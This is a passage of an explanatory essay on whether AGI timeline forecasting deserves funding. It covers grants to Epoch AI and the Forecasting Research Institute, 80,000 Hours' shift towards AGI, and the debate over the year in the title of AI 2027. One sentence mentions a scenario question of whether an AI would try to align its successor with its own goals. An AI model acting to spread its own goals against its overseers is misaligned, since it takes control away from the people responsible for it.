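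On the broader definition, timeline research received about as much in 2025 as the Forecasting Fund gave to everything else. If the fund's 2025 total includes the whole three-year grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, it overstates that year's spending. Spreading the grant over three years would reduce the total to about $9 million.

Measurement now receives far more money than forecasting. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, about five times the funding the AI Futures Project announced in 2025. This is consistent with the last few years, when new measurements changed forecasts more than new models did.

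### Four things donors might be buying

A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thought that people were confusing several kinds of forecasting work. The researcher, who is also a superforecaster, distinguished four:

- **Calibration:** developing techniques that make forecasts more accurate.
- **Adoption:** making forecasting more popular, for instance by building new platforms.
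- **Institutional capacity:** getting influential organisations to make forecasts as part of their normal work.
- **Public goods:** supporting groups whose forecasts many other people find useful.

The researcher thought more money for precise calibration would probably be wasted, because no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. Funding institutional capacity looked more promising to the researcher. Founders Pledge had recently paid an international security think tank to start a forecasting practice. Almost everyone the researcher interviewed about that grant saw the forecasts as close to a by-product of more valuable work, such as writing good questions and finding out exactly where colleagues disagreed.

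An economist who collects predictions of social science experiments took a more favourable view of research on calibration. Abramovitch had said that asking three smart people was more useful than asking a crowd. The economist replied that averaging as few as five forecasts brings much of the benefit of a crowd, and that people know this only because someone studied it. In the economist's own work, averaging cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what was left, which together would leave about 16% of the original error.

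That is a large gain, but researchers can learn to adjust their forecasts of experiments because they soon find out the results. There are no past AGI arrivals to learn from, so better techniques would probably improve timeline forecasts much less.

Timeline research is mainly a public good, so Abramovitch's objections to new platforms and to tiny improvements in accuracy are weak arguments against it. His demand for results is a stronger one. When Eli Lifland asked whether his criticism covered work like *AI 2027*, Abramovitch said it did, although such work wasn't his main target.

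### What can the public check?

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Abramovitch that he shared many of the concerns and that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". But he thought the research had already influenced important decisions. The table sorts his main examples by what an outsider can confirm.

| Example | What the public can check | What it can't check |
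|---|---|---|
| The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND reports cite the institute's work | The citations | Whether any reader made a different decision |
| Coefficient Giving asked researchers to propose better AI benchmarks | Its announcement, which cites the institute's 2022 tournament | How much the tournament influenced it |
| AI companies used the institute's work when deciding what safeguards their models need | Very little | Which rules changed, and whether they improved |
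| Senior US national security officials took advice and showed interest in its tests of AI forecasters | Very little | What they did with the advice |
| The institute did research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants | Very little | Which grants changed |

The benchmark example is the most useful because it links a published forecast to a specific decision. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also disagreed about AI's effects on society for reasons that had little to do with benchmark scores. Both findings suggested that researchers needed new tests. Coefficient Giving told the institute that the tournament had influenced its request, and Rosenberg claims only that the tournament "partially inspired" it. Coefficient Giving might well have made the request anyway, since anyone following benchmark scores could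 see that few tests were still difficult for AI.

The confidential examples could be more important, but outsiders can't tell whether their influence was good. One critic thought AI companies' safety policies were poor, and that advice based on superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that this work had mostly been about AI's possible use in biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. Abramovitch thought helping AI companies at all might do more harm than good.

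Rosenberg also questioned the comparison with malaria charities. He thought his institute should be compared with Epoch, think tanks and data publishers such as Our World in Data, which each help many users a little. Donors and governments are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thought it was worth spending a very small share of that on better-informed views.

His argument depends on how much timeline research improves other spending, which nobody has measured. Suppose the research costs $15 million a year and informs $1 billion of other spending. If all of that spending can benefit, the research pays for itself by making it 1.5% more effective. But only money whose best use depends on when advanced AI arrives can benefit. If that is a tenth of the total, the research has to make it 15% more effective.

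Another commenter argued that more funding could be worthwhile even if past funding was not. Suppose donors have spent $100 million on forecasting and received only $10 million of benefit, but another $10 million would raise the benefit to $30 million. They should spend it, even though the whole programme would still have lost money. This is correct, but it supports more funding only if there is reason to expect the next grant to do so much better than earlier ones. The commenter's reason was that donors had neglected to make forecasts easy for officials to use. Abramovitch was unimpressed, and compared this to a failing start-up that says it only needs better marketing.

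### Has a timeline forecast changed anyone's plans?

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Miles Brundage said he would reconsider that view if he saw several cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline work. A case would count only if the evidence available in 2022, which established AGI this century as a serious possibility, did not already justify the change.

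Brundage has since changed his mind, but for another reason. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he wrote that most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent, so someone has to show credibly that it is. He thought projections from measurements of AI's abilities, combined with analysis of particular policies, would be critical for this. He also thought people outside the industry should make the case, because officials often dismiss such claims from AI companies as hype.

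He still believed that many good policies don't depend on the exact date, so his new argument is about persuasion, an aim he had considered largely complete in 2022. The argument also remains a prediction. Brundage himself expected that governments could still respond slowly even if forecasts became very rigorous, as they did to repeated warnings about pandemics before COVID.

#### 80,000 Hours

The best-documented change of plan is at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. A main reason it gives in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* is that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted five years ago". It based this forecast on the resources going into AI development and the speed of recent progress.

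Part of the change would probably have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, many of its staff already prioritised it, and its advisers already favoured people interested in it. Staff could also see for themselves how quickly AI was improving.

The forecast seems to have affected how fast and how far 80,000 Hours moved towards AI, though not the direction. In 2025 the organisation almost stopped researching other careers, saying that it lacked the staff to cover AI well and wanted to do that first. Concern about AI doesn't explain this, because with a few decades to prepare, 80,000 Hours could have hired more people and continued to do both. Staff also decided against setting up a separate organisation for the AI work, partly because they thought the change was urgent.

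This comes close to meeting Brundage's condition, since evidence that AGI was plausible this century would not have justified such haste. It is harder to say whether the change was sensible. 80,000 Hours calls it a bet that might not pay off, and accepts that other causes will be more neglected as a result. In a later review, 80,000 Hours says it kept the narrower focus and launched a video programme.

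#### Funders

The evidence about funders is weaker. One advocate of genetic work on human intelligence claims that some funders refused to pay for it because they expected AGI to arrive too soon.

Some changes that look like responses to timelines have other explanations. In 2026 EA Funds, a grantmaker, announced that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund. In the announcement, EA Funds emphasised its forecast that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive and that AI safety has too few organisations to use it, rather than the shorter timelines that the funds' names suggest.

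#### AI 2027

A forecaster at the Swift Centre asked Abramovitch why *AI 2027* and Ajeya Cotra's work didn't count as results. The *AI 2027* website had about a million visitors, *The New York Times* covered it, and researchers who disagreed with its dates praised it. One of them, Neel Nanda, wrote on the AI Futures Project's fundraising page that *AI 2027* had made him think more about questions such as whether an AI would try to align its successor with its own goals.

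Plans that forecasting has changed are much harder to find. One group runs four-hour exercises in which players take roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company and act out the arrival of AGI. Two people said the exercise had led them to change their career path. The group had by then run about 35 exercises with 8 to 14 players each, or roughly 280 to 490 places, so fewer than 1% of players are known to have changed course. The true number may be higher, because these two volunteered the information.

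The Swift Centre forecaster also believed that the US vice president had read *AI 2027*. The vice president prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them, which suggests that *AI 2027*, if he read it, didn't persuade him to support its authors' call for a slowdown. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up its committee on advanced AI several months after *AI 2027* came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that *AI 2027* led to the order.

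*AI 2027* has therefore changed what many people talk about and, in a few known cases, what they do. If Abramovitch meant that forecasting had produced no results, he was wrong. But one organisation's change of strategy and two career changes are modest results for several years of work, unless the confidential cases are as important as Rosenberg believes.

### What harm have published timelines done?

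#### Encouraging a race

Someone who learns that AGI is near might try to build it first. Brundage recalled that in about 2017 many effective altruists were reluctant to discuss short timelines in public because they feared speeding up AI progress or competition over AGI. By 2022 most had stopped worrying about this. Brundage still worries about racing, and argued in his 2024 essay that treating AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies makes developers more likely to neglect safety and raises the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips.

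There is plenty of evidence of a race, but little evidence that published timelines contributed to it. AI companies have commercial reasons to hurry, and the United States and China were already rivals. The same forecasts also lead people to opposite conclusions. Lifland and his colleagues want companies to slow down, but an official who read their forecasts might decide to speed up.

#### Helping developers

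Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may help to advance AI. Its examples are the mathematics benchmark it made with OpenAI, its studies of what might limit the growth of AI models, and its research on how AI improves with scale. It says it chooses such projects to improve public understanding.

This is the best-supported harm, since the organisation that did the work acknowledges it, but nobody knows how large it is. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself, so Epoch's benchmark may have saved it only some time and trouble. Published research on scaling might help smaller companies more, because they can't afford to run the experiments themselves. Someone who wants AI to arrive sooner would count this as a benefit.

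Forecasts of dates alone probably help developers very little, because a company learns almost nothing about how to build AGI from hearing that a panel expects it in 2050.

#### Rushed personal decisions

This evidence is anecdotal, as is the earlier account of people who gave up slower projects to look for faster ones. The two people who changed careers after a four-hour exercise may have chosen hastily, or the exercise may have prompted them to act on something they had considered for years.

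80,000 Hours has a large audience, so its advice could do a lot of good or harm. It suggests readers check whether their actions fit their own timelines and consider work that pays off sooner. It also warns that AGI by 2030 is far from guaranteed and that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. To find out whether people are rushing, someone would need to follow those who changed their plans and compare them with similar people who didn't. A reader who left a doctorate in 2025 because of a forecast could already say whether they regret it.

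#### The year in the title

The most detailed argument about harm concerns the title of *AI 2027*. A reader commenting on Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* asked why the authors had chosen 2027 when Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 by publication and Lifland's was later still. The reader found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year instead of the median. The reader also argued that the public already found the story far-fetched, and that if 2027 passed uneventfully, many people would conclude that the authors were always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. The reader thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept it relevant for longer.

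Lifland replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo later changed his view, but by then the draft was nearly finished, and pushing every event back a year would have been a lot of work. The scenario represented Kokotajlo's view because the authors thought one person should have the final say, and the others considered 2027 plausible enough. Lifland thinks a scenario can use any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast if the authors are open about it. He conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's.

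A commenter called Linch defended the choice with an analogy. Someone who expects a project to take six months might, if asked to describe it step by step, produce a plan that takes four, because the six months include delays they can't predict individually. The four-month plan is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise. Similarly, a scenario in which nothing unexpected goes wrong will finish earlier than the author's median. The critic replied that such a scenario shows events going faster than expected, and that leaders in the field should be more cautious in public. Linch thought one could just as easily argue that prudence means warning people about a serious danger that may come early, even if it probably won't.

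Both arguments are reasonable, but Lifland's rule has a drawback that he didn't mention. A year at the 15th percentile of a forecast has an 85% chance of passing before the event happens. Even the most likely year usually passes before the event, as in the hypothetical forecast in the first section. Authors who name such a year will probably look wrong, even if their forecast is excellent.

Being open about the median helps only if people notice, and *The Guardian* and others still misreported the group's forecasts. A critic who showed people an 80,000 Hours video about *AI 2027* said some of them dismissed it as more AI hype. These are signs of confusion and distrust, but they don't show that anyone lost trust in the authors.

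The larger loss of credibility that critics predict can't have happened yet, because 2027 hasn't begun. Abramovitch expects the scenario to be wrong even if its events take twice as long as described, and thinks people concerned about AI safety will look like the boy who cried wolf. One of his examples is the scenario's claim that by June 2027 most of the staff at its leading AI company can no longer contribute anything useful. Doubling the time from publication moves that date to August 2029, when people will be able to check whether he was right about it.

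Lifland shares the worry but is unsure how serious it is. He thinks many people would still give the authors some credit if that event happened in 2030. So far, he has found that readers tend to ask whether events are moving towards the scenario rather than whether each date is right. He accepts that this may be only because events have resembled the scenario up to now.

The group's forecasts of November 2026 make the title look less reckless than it did a year earlier. But they still give at least a 35% chance that AI won't be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If it can't, critics will be able to cite the year in the title against the group.

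Ord suggested that it would be safer to tell the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is accurate and hard to ridicule later, but few people would read a story about it. The AI Futures Project has since put another year in a title. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects, so people who read the year as a forecast will again be misled, this time into thinking the group expects a long wait.
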